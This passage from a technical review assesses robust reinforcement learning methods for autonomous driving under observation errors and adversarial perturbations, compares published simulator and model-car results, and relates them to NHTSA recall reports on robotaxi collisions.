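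A clearer experiment would compare how much each policy's performance drops when observation errors are added and nothing else changes. In a hypothetical example, the robust policy crashes in 4% of episodes with correct observations and 10% with false ones, while the ordinary policy crashes in 12% and 30%. The robust policy is 20 points better with errors, but it is already 8 points better without them, so only the remaining 12 points measure robustness to observation errors. The 2024 version has the right structure for this calculation, but its collision rates are zero, so the calculation can only use the efficiency return.

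The HDVs should behave the same way in training and testing, and both policies should face the same starting positions and traffic in each episode. Differences between easy and hard episodes, such as those that may have raised both highway scores by 7.4 points, would then largely cancel out. A separate test could change the HDVs' behaviour while keeping all observations correct. Together, the two tests would show how much of the 2023 gap came from each cause.

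The experiment should also vary what the safety controller observes. If the policy receives false positions while the controller receives true ones, any additional loss comes from the policy's decisions. Giving both false positions measures the complete system, which is what matters on the road. The scenario must be hard enough for some vehicles to crash, or robust and non-robust training will again both result in zero crashes.

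Random offsets should stay in the tests because real sensors produce them, but a worst-case critic is meant to protect against the most harmful errors, and no one has tested whether it does in these CARLA scenarios. Shi and colleagues describe an adversary that would suit this test, although they use it for training. The simulator randomly picks one vehicle to receive false data and one of its neighbours to be misperceived. A neural network that sees all the vehicles' observations then chooses the most disruptive error within a fixed bound. For a fair comparison, each finished policy would need its own newly trained adversary, as in the robot experiments.

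Finally, the comparison needs a third policy, trained with ordinary MAPPO on observations that contain errors of the expected size. This is the simplest alternative to worst-case training and needs no additional critic. The 2024 experiment doesn't include it, so even if the worst-case critic had clearly performed better, the experiment would not have shown whether ordinary training on noisy observations could do as well.

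## Other robust learning methods tested in driving simulators

The CARLA tests of the worst-case critic used random errors and offsets, which may be far less harmful than the worst possible ones. Studies of other methods have tested driving policies against deliberate attacks, and policies with ordinary training performed badly. On one simulated highway, misleading observations raised a standard algorithm's collision rate from about 3% of episodes to 41%.

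### An adversary that learns during training

In *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) train a single vehicle in the traffic simulator SUMO. The vehicle observes 15 numbers: the relative distances and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and its own speed, acceleration and lane. It can keep its speed, accelerate, brake or change lanes to either side.

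A second network, the adversary, receives the true state and outputs a bounded error for the observation. It learns to choose the error that most changes the policy's action probabilities, while the policy learns to collect reward and keep that change small. This method resembles the policy-change penalty described earlier, but it uses a trained network instead of a new search at every update. During training, the vehicle drives using correct observations, and the false ones are used only to compute the loss.

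The adversary also outputs a probability $\Delta(a)$ for each action and learns to favour actions with low Q-values. The critic's target includes both outputs:

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s')Q(s',a)-\beta(1-\alpha)D_{JS}+\alpha\beta\sum_a\Delta(a)Q(s',a)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the policy changes and lies between 0 and 1. The last term lowers the value of a state where some action would be disastrous, even if no permitted error could make the policy take that action. Worst-case Q-learning considers only the actions that the policy could take under a permitted error, so it can be less pessimistic.

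The paper argues that these values converge because the adversary's terms act like part of the reward. But the last term contains $Q$ itself, so a round of updates can multiply an error in $Q$ by $\gamma(1+\alpha\beta)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the argument works only if $\alpha\beta$ is below about 0.01. He, Huang and Lv leave theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future work.

### What the safety mask does

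Before the vehicle acts, a safety mask sets the probability of certain actions to zero. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from Intel that computes a minimum following distance from the two vehicles' speeds and braking abilities. The mask blocks acceleration if the vehicle ahead is too close, braking if the vehicle behind is too close, and a lane change if a vehicle in the next lane is too close.

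Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower needs one second to build up to braking at 4 m/s². The minimum distance is then about 71 metres. If the follower estimates the leader's speed as 33 m/s, the calculated minimum drops to about 59 metres. This mask has no margin for such errors, unlike the robust shield in the CARLA tests.

The mask does not guarantee safety, even when observations are correct. If other vehicles are too close in front, behind and in both neighbouring lanes, the mask only allows the autonomous vehicle to keep its current speed. It then cannot brake, even though it may need to.

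He, Huang and Lv trained each method five times, in normal traffic only, and tested each trained policy in about 100 episodes per condition. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, first with correct observations and then under attack. (It assumes that the paper's collision counts are per ten episodes, as its test procedure suggests.)

| Method | Light traffic | Normal traffic | Dense traffic |
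|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, non-robust | 8.8 / 78.6 | 13.2 / 90.2 | 42.4 / 99.2 |
| Soft actor-critic, non-robust | 0.6 / 13.0 | 2.8 / 41.4 | 7.2 / 64.2 |
| OARL, robust without a mask | 0.2 / 2.2 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 21.8 / 15.8 |
| Learned adversary with mask | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The complete system had no collisions in about 3,000 episodes, which is a strong result, but none of the methods it was compared with had a mask. He, Huang and Lv attribute the fewer collisions during training to the mask. The paper describes the mask's input as the state and the attacked policy's input as a perturbed state, so the mask may have received true distances throughout.

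The policy may also have stopped responding much to traffic. The divergence between its action probabilities with and without the attack was about $10^{-12}$, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for soft actor-critic. A policy that always favors acceleration would score just as well on this measure, and the mask would still hold it back behind slower cars. Testing the mask with ordinary soft actor-critic would show how much the adversary contributes.

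The main text gives the error bound only as a scale factor, not in metres. The adversary searches for changes in the policy, harmful or not, which may be why OARL crashed less often under attack in dense traffic.

### Searching for harmful errors by trial

Observation adversarial reinforcement learning (OARL) is probably the method that He and other researchers developed for lane changes, in which an attacker uses Bayesian optimization to search for harmful errors. The attacker needs no access to the inside of the policy. It tries an error, records the effect, and fits a statistical model to all the results so far. It then uses the model to choose the next error, which is either one with a large predicted effect or one of a kind whose effects are still uncertain.

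*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) describes the attacker's target as the change in the policy, again measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) reports that the attacker in related work by He and Lv tries to cause a collision. Aiming for a collision is closer to the worst case in an SA-MDP, where only lost return counts.

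A search of this kind needs few trials when the observation has few entries, but it gets harder with each vehicle added and must be repeated for each new state. A trained adversary network produces its output in one pass, though it may miss errors that a search would find.

If OARL is this method, its results are better evidence for robust training than those of the system with the mask. In normal traffic, the attack raised soft actor-critic's collision rate by 39 percentage points and OARL's by 0.4 points. The 2023 CARLA experiment did not allow this comparison.

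With correct observations, however, OARL crashed more than twice as often as soft actor-critic in normal traffic and three times as often in dense traffic. In normal traffic it also drove faster, at 32.3 metres per second compared with 29.1, so its robustness may not have caused the extra crashes. PPO drove at nearly the same speed as OARL and crashed almost twice as often.

He, Huang and Lv also tested the highway policies on an on-ramp, which the policies had never encountered in training. Under attack, PPO merged successfully in 91% of episodes, soft actor-critic in 94%, OARL in 99% and the system with the mask in 100%. PPO's average speed fell from 16.9 to 3.4 metres per second, so many of its successful merges must have been very slow.

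### Estimating the risk among several vehicles

Wang, Wang and Aouf train three vehicles to cross T-junctions in CARLA with one shared policy. Each vehicle uses its own camera image and five numbers describing its controls, speed and lane position, and exchanges image features with the others. The attack changes only the images, so it tests faulty perception, not false position reports.

The attacker knows the policy network and changes the image in 20 steps, each in the direction that makes the policy accelerate harder and steer the wrong way. The attack strength is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this limits the total change, the limit is about 26 of 255 brightness levels. However, the printed formula allows a change of that size at every step and sets no overall limit.

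A risk estimate helps the vehicles learn to avoid each other. It assumes that two vehicles keep their speed and direction, and computes when each would be in the zone where their paths cross. The risk is the time both are in the zone divided by the time from the first entry to the last exit. If one vehicle would be in the zone from 2 to 4 seconds from now and the other from 3 to 5, the risk is one third. Risks with several vehicles are combined as if they were independent, so risks of one third and one half give a total of two thirds.

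A risk network learns to predict safety over the rest of the episode, just as a critic predicts reward. The policy update favours actions that turn out safer than predicted. It also includes a credit term for each vehicle's contribution to the total risk. The printed formula adds this term to the advantage, but it should subtract it, because adding it would reinforce the actions of the vehicle that causes the most danger.

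Two further parts deal with the attack: a policy-change penalty applied to attacked images, and a constraint that requires the predicted safety to satisfy a barrier condition. The barrier is a learned network used only during training, so it gives no guarantee on the road.

The paper compares the full method with MAPPO and with a "risk-only" version, which has the risk network but no adversarial training. These are the percentages of successful crossings, averaged over the three vehicles, with 50 episodes per condition:

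| Method | No attack | Vehicle 1 attacked | Vehicle 2 attacked | Vehicle 3 attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, non-robust | 81 | 63 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Risk-only | 97 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 52 |
| Full method | 98 | 95 | 90 | 91 | 84 |

Adding adversarial training to the risk-only version raised success by only 1 point without an attack but by 32 points when all vehicles were attacked. Most of its benefit therefore came from resistance to false images rather than better driving. The risk network alone accounts for the other 39 points of the gain over MAPPO under attack, although it was not designed to handle false observations.

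Misleading one vehicle also endangered the others. When the attack targeted only vehicle 3, MAPPO's success rate for vehicle 2 fell from 66% to 10%. Vehicle 2 may have used false features from vehicle 3, or vehicle 3 may have driven into vehicle 2's path.

The full method was trained on the same kind of attack used in the tests, which gives it an advantage it could lose against a new attack. In a second scenario, with a four-way intersection and seven other cars, its success rate fell from 79% to 52% when all three vehicles were attacked. The success rate of ERNIE, another robust method, fell from 74% to 24%. The paper doesn't report results for a non-robust method in this scenario.

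### Planning around many likely failures

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer's planner generates many errors that could cause a collision and accounts for all of them when planning. It controls one of two cars at a simulated four-way intersection. The sensor's measurements of the other car's position and velocity contain normally distributed noise.

This noise rarely causes collisions. The researchers found roughly 5,000 in about 800 million simulations, which took three weeks to run. They trained diffusion models to produce sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision from a given starting position. The original models took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences, while faster versions trained to imitate them took 0.28 seconds.

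At each decision, the planner works as follows:

1. It generates 200 sequences of future sensor errors.
2. It simulates each one, with both cars following a standard rule for acceleration called the Intelligent Driver Model.
3. It keeps the 40 simulations in which the cars come closest to each other.
4. It computes the path that keeps the vehicle as far as possible from the nearest position the other car occupies in any of the 40.

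The last step still calculates a worst case, but over sampled failures instead of every error within a bound. A very unlikely error affects the plan only if the model generates it. The planner therefore requires a realistic noise distribution, unlike a worst-case critic, which requires only an error bound.

The samples are less representative than the idea requires. For a car coming from the north, the original model covered 90% of the known variety of failures, while the fast model covered only 20%. Except when the other car came from the south, fewer than 3% of the fast models' sequences caused a collision, so most of the 40 simulations were near misses.

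In 130,000 runs each, the planner had 11 collisions and the Intelligent Driver Model had 29, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both were so slow that the vehicle failed to reach its destination in time in about 86% of runs. The planner was not compared with a learned policy, so the result does not directly show how robust training compares with non-robust training.

It also isn't clear that the generated failures prevented the collisions. Near the intersection, where the models no longer apply, the planner instead computes the standard acceleration for several possible positions of the other car and uses the lowest. This cautious rule might have prevented some collisions by itself, and the study does not test it separately.

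Two of the numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The printed noise variance implies a typical error of more than 60 lane widths, so the noise must be on some other scale. The standard driver crashed about once in 4,500 runs in the final test but only once in 160,000 in the initial simulations, which supposedly used the same settings.

### Weighting the bad tail of returns

Risk-sensitive learning considers how likely the bad outcomes are. Li and colleagues, whose adaptive barrier came up earlier, use the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes:

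$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\frac1\beta\int_0^\beta F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Here $Z$ is the return and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is its $\tau$-quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$. The expression equals the average return when $\beta=1$ and approaches the worst return as $\beta$ approaches 0.

Each of five critics predicts 32 quantiles of the return for an action. With $\beta=0.25$, the action's score is the average of the lowest eight. If the quantiles are evenly spaced, the lowest one lies at a probability of about 1.6%, so a crash with a probability of 1% could be missing from the estimate.

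The intersection example, where braking is always worth 51.5, shows when the objectives disagree. The value of accelerating under each objective, and the action it selects, are:

| Chance that an HDV runs the light | Average return | Worst 25% of returns | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.8, accelerate | 59.1, accelerate | −188, brake |
| 5% | 56.5, accelerate | 17.9, brake | −188, brake |
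| 10% | 43.7, brake | −33.6, brake | −188, brake |

When the crash probability is 1%, tail risk and worst case select different actions because the crash makes up only a small part of the worst quarter of outcomes. Planning for the worst case isn't always safer. If one manoeuvre returns −200 once in 1,000 attempts and 60 otherwise, while another returns −150 half the time, worst-case planning selects the second because −150 is better than −200. Tail risk selects the first, which averages about 59 over its worst quarter of outcomes, compared with −150 for the second.

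The tail includes only what the critics learned from training. If the training observations were correct, the tail reflects unlucky traffic but not false observations. A designer could add realistic errors to the training data, but a rare and very harmful error might still carry too little weight.

Li and colleagues tested their vehicle at intersections without traffic lights in the simulator Highway-Env, with correct observations. Comparing two versions without a barrier comes closest to isolating the effect of optimizing for tail risk. The first is an ordinary soft actor-critic with several critics, and the second learns the distribution of returns and maximizes the average of the worst ones. The success rate was 78.9% for the first version and 89.4% for the second, and the share of episodes with a collision or traffic violation was 15.2% and 10.1%. For left turns in denser traffic than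 in training, the second version reduced the violation rate from 28.5% to 15.5%.

The ordinary version's success rate had a standard deviation of 14 points. If that is the spread across the three training runs, the 10.5-point gap in success rate is weak evidence. Learning the return distribution may also help on its own, since a rival method that does so had a violation rate of 14.6%, compared with 21.1% for plain soft actor-critic.

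Changing $\beta$ gives more direct evidence about tail risk. Training on the ordinary average led to more violations, while a very small $\beta$ made normal traffic look so dangerous that the vehicle tended to freeze. Setting $\beta$ to 0.25 was a compromise. With the adaptive barrier added, the system succeeded in about 92% of ordinary episodes, compared with 75% for plain soft actor-critic, but drove about 15% more slowly.

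Tail estimates can also show when a vehicle needs help. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a vehicle at CARLA intersections and give it advice from a rule-based driver when its return estimates are uncertain. In fairly dense traffic, success rose from 67% to 74% when the vehicle followed the advice for several steps, but stayed at 67% when it followed the advice for one step at a time, so the gain came from the advice and not from tail risk alone. The tests contained no false observations.

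### Comparing the methods

The table includes the worst-case critic from the 2023 CARLA experiment for reference.

| Method | What must be known about the error | Perturbations in training | Learning vehicles | Gain over non-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary with mask | A bound | Yes, in the loss | One | Collisions under attack: 41% to 0%, partly or wholly from the mask |
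| Bayesian optimization attacker | A bound | Yes | One | Collisions under attack: 41% to 7%, if OARL is this method |
| Risk estimator and constraint | The type and strength of image attack | Yes | Three | Success with all vehicles attacked: 13% to 84% |
| Diffusion-based planner | The noise distribution | Yes, to train the failure sampler | None; one vehicle plans | Not measured; 29 to 11 collisions against a rule-based driver |
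| Tail risk, without barrier | Nothing, but errors absent from training are ignored | No | One | Success with correct observations: 79% to 89% |
| Worst-case critic | A bound | Only hypothetical ones | Several | Episodes without a collision: 69% to 86% |

These gains cannot be used to rank the methods, because each comes from a different test. The errors include changed pixels, false distances and random noise, and none of the four methods that address them has a stated error size that converts to metres. Three of the attacks, or close versions of them, were also used to train the methods that later withstood them. Even with correct observations, soft actor-critic crashed in 3% of episodes on the SUMO highway and had violations in 21% at the Highway-Env intersections, so the intersection test left much more room for improvement.

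How robust a method appears can depend more on the test than on the algorithm. MAPPO lost hardly any return to random offsets at one CARLA intersection, where model predictive control carried out its manoeuvres. At another CARLA intersection, MAPPO ran without that controller, and attacks on the camera images made most of its crossings fail.

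## Evidence from physical vehicles and from road incidents

Observation errors on a physical vehicle come from the sensors, the software and the radio, and nobody knows their exact size, whereas in a simulator the experimenter chooses them. Smith and colleagues trained their policies in the CARLA simulator and then, without further training, tested them with such physical errors on model cars one-tenth the size of real ones.

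### The one-tenth-scale cars

Each car carries a LiDAR, a depth camera and a sensor for its own motion. It broadcasts its planned action and its estimated position, velocity and heading over Wi-Fi. An onboard computer runs the policy and the safety shield ten times a second.

Messages between the cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues put the delay in full-scale vehicle networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds, so they trained the policies with longer, random delays. They also held messages back by up to 300 milliseconds.

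The gap between messages adds to the delay. The paper gives the message rate as five per second in its main text and ten in its appendix. At the lower rate, a car's latest information about a neighbour can be 220 milliseconds old. At one metre per second, the reference speed in the reward, the neighbour moves 22 centimetres in that time, about half the length of a model car. Another 0.3 seconds of delay increases the distance to 52 centimetres.

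The cars drove on a three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, each with zero, one or two obstacles. The "full system" in the table has the worst-case critic, a safety controller, communication and training with delays, which were either fixed at two time steps or varied between zero and five. Each cell lists the results for zero, one and two obstacles. The times are presumably in seconds.

| Variant | Collisions, either track | Time, highway | Time, oval |
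|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, varying delay, MPC | 0, 0, 0 | 33.1, 34.0, 34.5 | 47.5, 48.6, 50.2 |
| Full system, fixed delay, MPC | 0, 0, 0 | 33.6, 34.8, 35.2 | 48.2, 49.7, 51.4 |
| Full system, varying delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 34.2, 35.4, 36.1 | 48.1, 49.4, 51.6 |
| Full system, fixed delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 34.8, 36.0, 36.8 | 48.9, 50.3, 52.4 |
| Safe-RMM: MPC, trained without delay | 0, 1, 2 | 34.5, 35.3, 36.1 | 50.2, 51.5, 53.0 |
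| PID, no shield | 1, 2, 3 | 36.8, 37.5, 38.0 | 51.3, 52.5, 53.1 |
| PID with shield, no communication | 0, 1, 1 | 36.7, 37.9, 39.5 | 54.8, 56.2, 57.1 |
| Domain randomization | 2, 3, 5 | 36.5, 37.8, 39.2 | 52.0, 57.6, 59.0 |

### Which part of the system prevented collisions

The collision counts have a single column because they are identical on the two tracks for all eight variants. If collisions happened independently on each track, the chance of such a match would be far below one in a thousand. The paper may have pooled the two tracks, or someone may have copied one set of numbers by mistake, so it is safer to treat the counts as one set of results.

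Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs each entry represents. Counting each entry once, the full system has 12 entries, all without a collision. If each entry were a single run, that record would still be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 22%.

The clearest comparison is between training with and without delays. Safe-RMM, the 2024 method with the worst-case critic and MPC, was trained without delays and had three collisions. The full system with MPC, trained with varying delays, had none. If the two were equally safe and made the same number of runs, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three collisions were Safe-RMM's, so this is weak evidence that training with delays improves safety.

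Cars without a shield had six collisions. In the paper's table, they were slower than the full system in all six conditions, although the text describes them as faster in some scenarios. Cars without communication had two collisions. With no obstacles, they took 7% longer on the highway and 14% longer on the oval than the full system with PID control and varying delays.

No variant removed only the worst-case critic, so these tests support the system as a whole but cannot show what the critic adds. The closest to a non-robust policy is the domain randomization policy, which was trained with random noise in its observations. The paper describes it as lacking the structured parts of the framework, which suggests that it had no shield and perhaps no worst-case critic. It had ten collisions, compared with six for the robust policy without a shield. If the two were equally safe, a gap at least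 this large in the robust policy's favour would occur by chance about 23% of the time. In the simulator, the robust policy without a shield collided more often than the domain randomization policy.

This study directly compares robust and non-robust training only in simulation, where both policies crashed about equally often. The newest version of the paper lists the same two-step delay for both policies, which removes one doubt about the comparison. It also lists two collisions for the shielded policy with a return of 129.52, whereas an earlier version listed none.

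### How often the shield intervened

In the hardware trials, the policies relied on the shield, which changed their actions in about 14.2% of steps (11.4% with communication and 18.7% without). At ten decisions a second, this is slightly more than one correction per second with communication and almost two without.

Most corrections happened when a car approached fast while messages were late, when a leading car braked before its messages showed it, or when a car misjudged the lanes because it had drifted or something blocked its view.

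A lower intervention rate can mean that the policy chose better actions or that the shield relied on an incorrect position and missed a danger. Collisions fell along with interventions when the cars could communicate, so better actions are the more likely explanation.

The intervention rate would also be a practical way to compare robust and non-robust training on hardware, because one minute of driving gives 600 decisions, while collisions are rare and damage the cars. But Smith and colleagues don't report the rate for a non-robust policy.

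### How simulated errors compare with realistic ones

*Fusion or Confusion?*, a simulation study, found a median position error below one metre for correctly matched vehicles. If the random errors of up to 3 metres in the 2024 CARLA tests were evenly distributed, their median size was 1.5 metres. The persistent offsets of 4 metres or more were several times larger than the median error in *Fusion or Confusion?*, so they make more sense as a model of rare failures or late messages than of everyday sensor noise.

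Late messages can produce errors of that size. If a full-size car sends its position five times a second and each message takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the latest position received can be 0.4 seconds old. At 12.5 metres per second, the car can be 5 metres ahead of that position.

If the car changes speed in the meantime, the reported speed is wrong too:

| Since the last message, the car has | True position relative to the report | True speed relative to the report |
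|---|---|---|
| kept its speed | 5.0 m further on | the same |
| braked at 8 m/s² | 4.4 m further on | 3.2 m/s slower |
| accelerated at 3 m/s² | 5.2 m further on | 1.2 m/s faster |

An accelerating car therefore seems farther back and slower than it is, the error that made a collision course look safe at the intersection. When a CAV follows a braking car, the leader seems closer than it is but also faster, so the two errors partly cancel. The 2023 CARLA offsets can't represent this second case, because the speed error was always half the position error and so the two had the same sign.

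### Wrong predictions on the road

An automated vehicle can misjudge another vehicle in ways other than getting its position or speed wrong. In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. A recall for defective driving software usually means a software update. Several defect reports describe collisions that followed a wrong prediction.

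On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a two-section articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) states that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

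More accurate sensors might not have prevented this crash. The rear section of the bus was directly ahead of the car, but the software predicted that section's motion from another part of the bus, which the car could no longer detect.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to software that could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

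The second contact shows that such errors can repeat across a fleet. Using a separate worst-case critic for each vehicle means assuming that its teammates behave normally, but vehicles with the same software may all make the same mistake, even without exchanging data.

The report does not describe the path the software predicted. Suppose the software expected the pickup to move along its own axis, 10 degrees off its true direction. At 10 metres per second, the prediction would be about 3.5 metres off to the side after two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. The CARLA tests include no sideways errors.

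A Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. It might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to react in time.

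Here, the seemingly cautious assumption that another car would enter the lane led to a collision. The other car's worst-case behaviour depends on the robotaxi's own plan. It may be to keep going if the robotaxi plans to pass in front, or to stop if the robotaxi plans to pass behind. A robust planner would have to consider both.

### Whether observation bounds cover prediction errors

A prediction error can grow quickly even when every measurement is exact. Suppose the software predicts that a bus will keep its speed, but the bus brakes at 2 m/s². The predicted position is 1 metre too far ahead after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three.

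Training for observation errors may still give some protection. A vehicle that prepares for the bus to be 3 metres closer and 3 metres per second slower than observed allows for a position error of $3+3t$ metres after $t$ seconds. This covers the bus's braking for about 3.8 seconds, but only for the first 1.3 seconds if the bus brakes at 8 m/s².

A designer could also address prediction errors by treating the predicted path as an observation, with an error bound that widens over time. The worst-case critic would then account for the actions that a wrong prediction could cause. The CARLA policies take current positions and speeds as input, not predicted paths, so those experiments did not test this version.

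The Cruise, Waymo and Zoox reports do not describe how the companies trained their planners or whether they used reinforcement learning. The collisions are therefore not evidence against non-robust training or in favour of robust training. The reports also do not show whether any of the three companies used a worst-case critic on public roads.

Each company began installing new software within nine days of its collision, and Cruise had updated its whole fleet two days after its own. Such updates fix failures the company already knows about. Robust training could help with errors nobody has seen yet, but only if the perturbation set includes them.

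### Hidden and undetected vehicles

A Waymo crash on 8 May 2026 resembles the intersection example, in which a false report of a clear road makes the CAV accelerate. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car-news site AutoSpies, reports that police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. The robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal, and then cross-traffic briefly blocked its view of him. The intersection looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

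Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report on a Waymo collision, probably concerns the same crash. It describes a similar collision in Austin in May 2026, at 8 miles per hour (13 km/h), with no reported injuries.

The robotaxi could have avoided this crash by keeping the officer's signal in memory. A bound on position error would not have helped, because the hidden vehicle had no reported position.

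A perturbation set could allow the adversary to delete vehicles from the observation. Every empty intersection would look the same as one with an undetected car. With the values from the earlier example, planning for the worst case would mean braking at every apparently clear intersection, which would reduce the return by 17.9 units each time. If only one crossing in 1,000 had an undetected car, the value of a crash would have to be below about −18,000, instead of −200, for braking to have the higher average return.

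Assuming hidden vehicles only in places that the sensors cannot see, such as behind the obstruction in this crash, would let the vehicle drive normally at open intersections and slow down at blocked ones.

A system can also lose an object it has already detected. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes rare cases in which a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving next to a person lying on the ground could start driving without continuing to detect the person. The same limitation applies here, although the lost object is a person rather than a vehicle.

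In other incidents, it is unclear where the mistake arose. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, a company with about 200 automated vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) notes that the regulator cited 21 incidents reported between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA says the crashes happened in Dallas and Austin. Carrier Management (2026) reports that crash videos showed some Avride vehicles cutting in front of other vehicles while changing lanes, some not braking for traffic ahead, and some hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. Avride replied that other road users' actions had led to many of the incidents.

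A vehicle that changes lanes into another's path may have failed to detect the other vehicle, misjudged its speed or accepted too small a gap. Training for bounded observation errors would be most relevant to misjudged speed. The videos alone can't show how many of the Avride crashes had that cause.

### When braking causes the collision

In the intersection example, braking is always worth 51.5, so unnecessary caution only reduces efficiency somewhat. When other traffic is following a vehicle, hard braking can cause a collision. Zoox reported two such cases from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the vehicle from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes approached another test vehicle quickly from the rear.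 The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

NHTSA examined hard braking by Zoox vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, although it considered the severity and likelihood low and its preliminary view was that neither of the two issues was a defect.

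These collisions expose a problem with worst-case training, although they were not tests of it. Suppose the CAV at the intersection may have failed to detect both an HDV running the light and a motorcycle close behind. Accelerating has a worst case of −188, as before. If braking can also lead to a crash valued at −200, its worst case is $2+0.99\times(-200)=-196$. A planner that compares only the worst cases therefore accelerates, because accelerating earns a higher immediate reward. A sensible choice would have to account for how likely and how severe each collision is.
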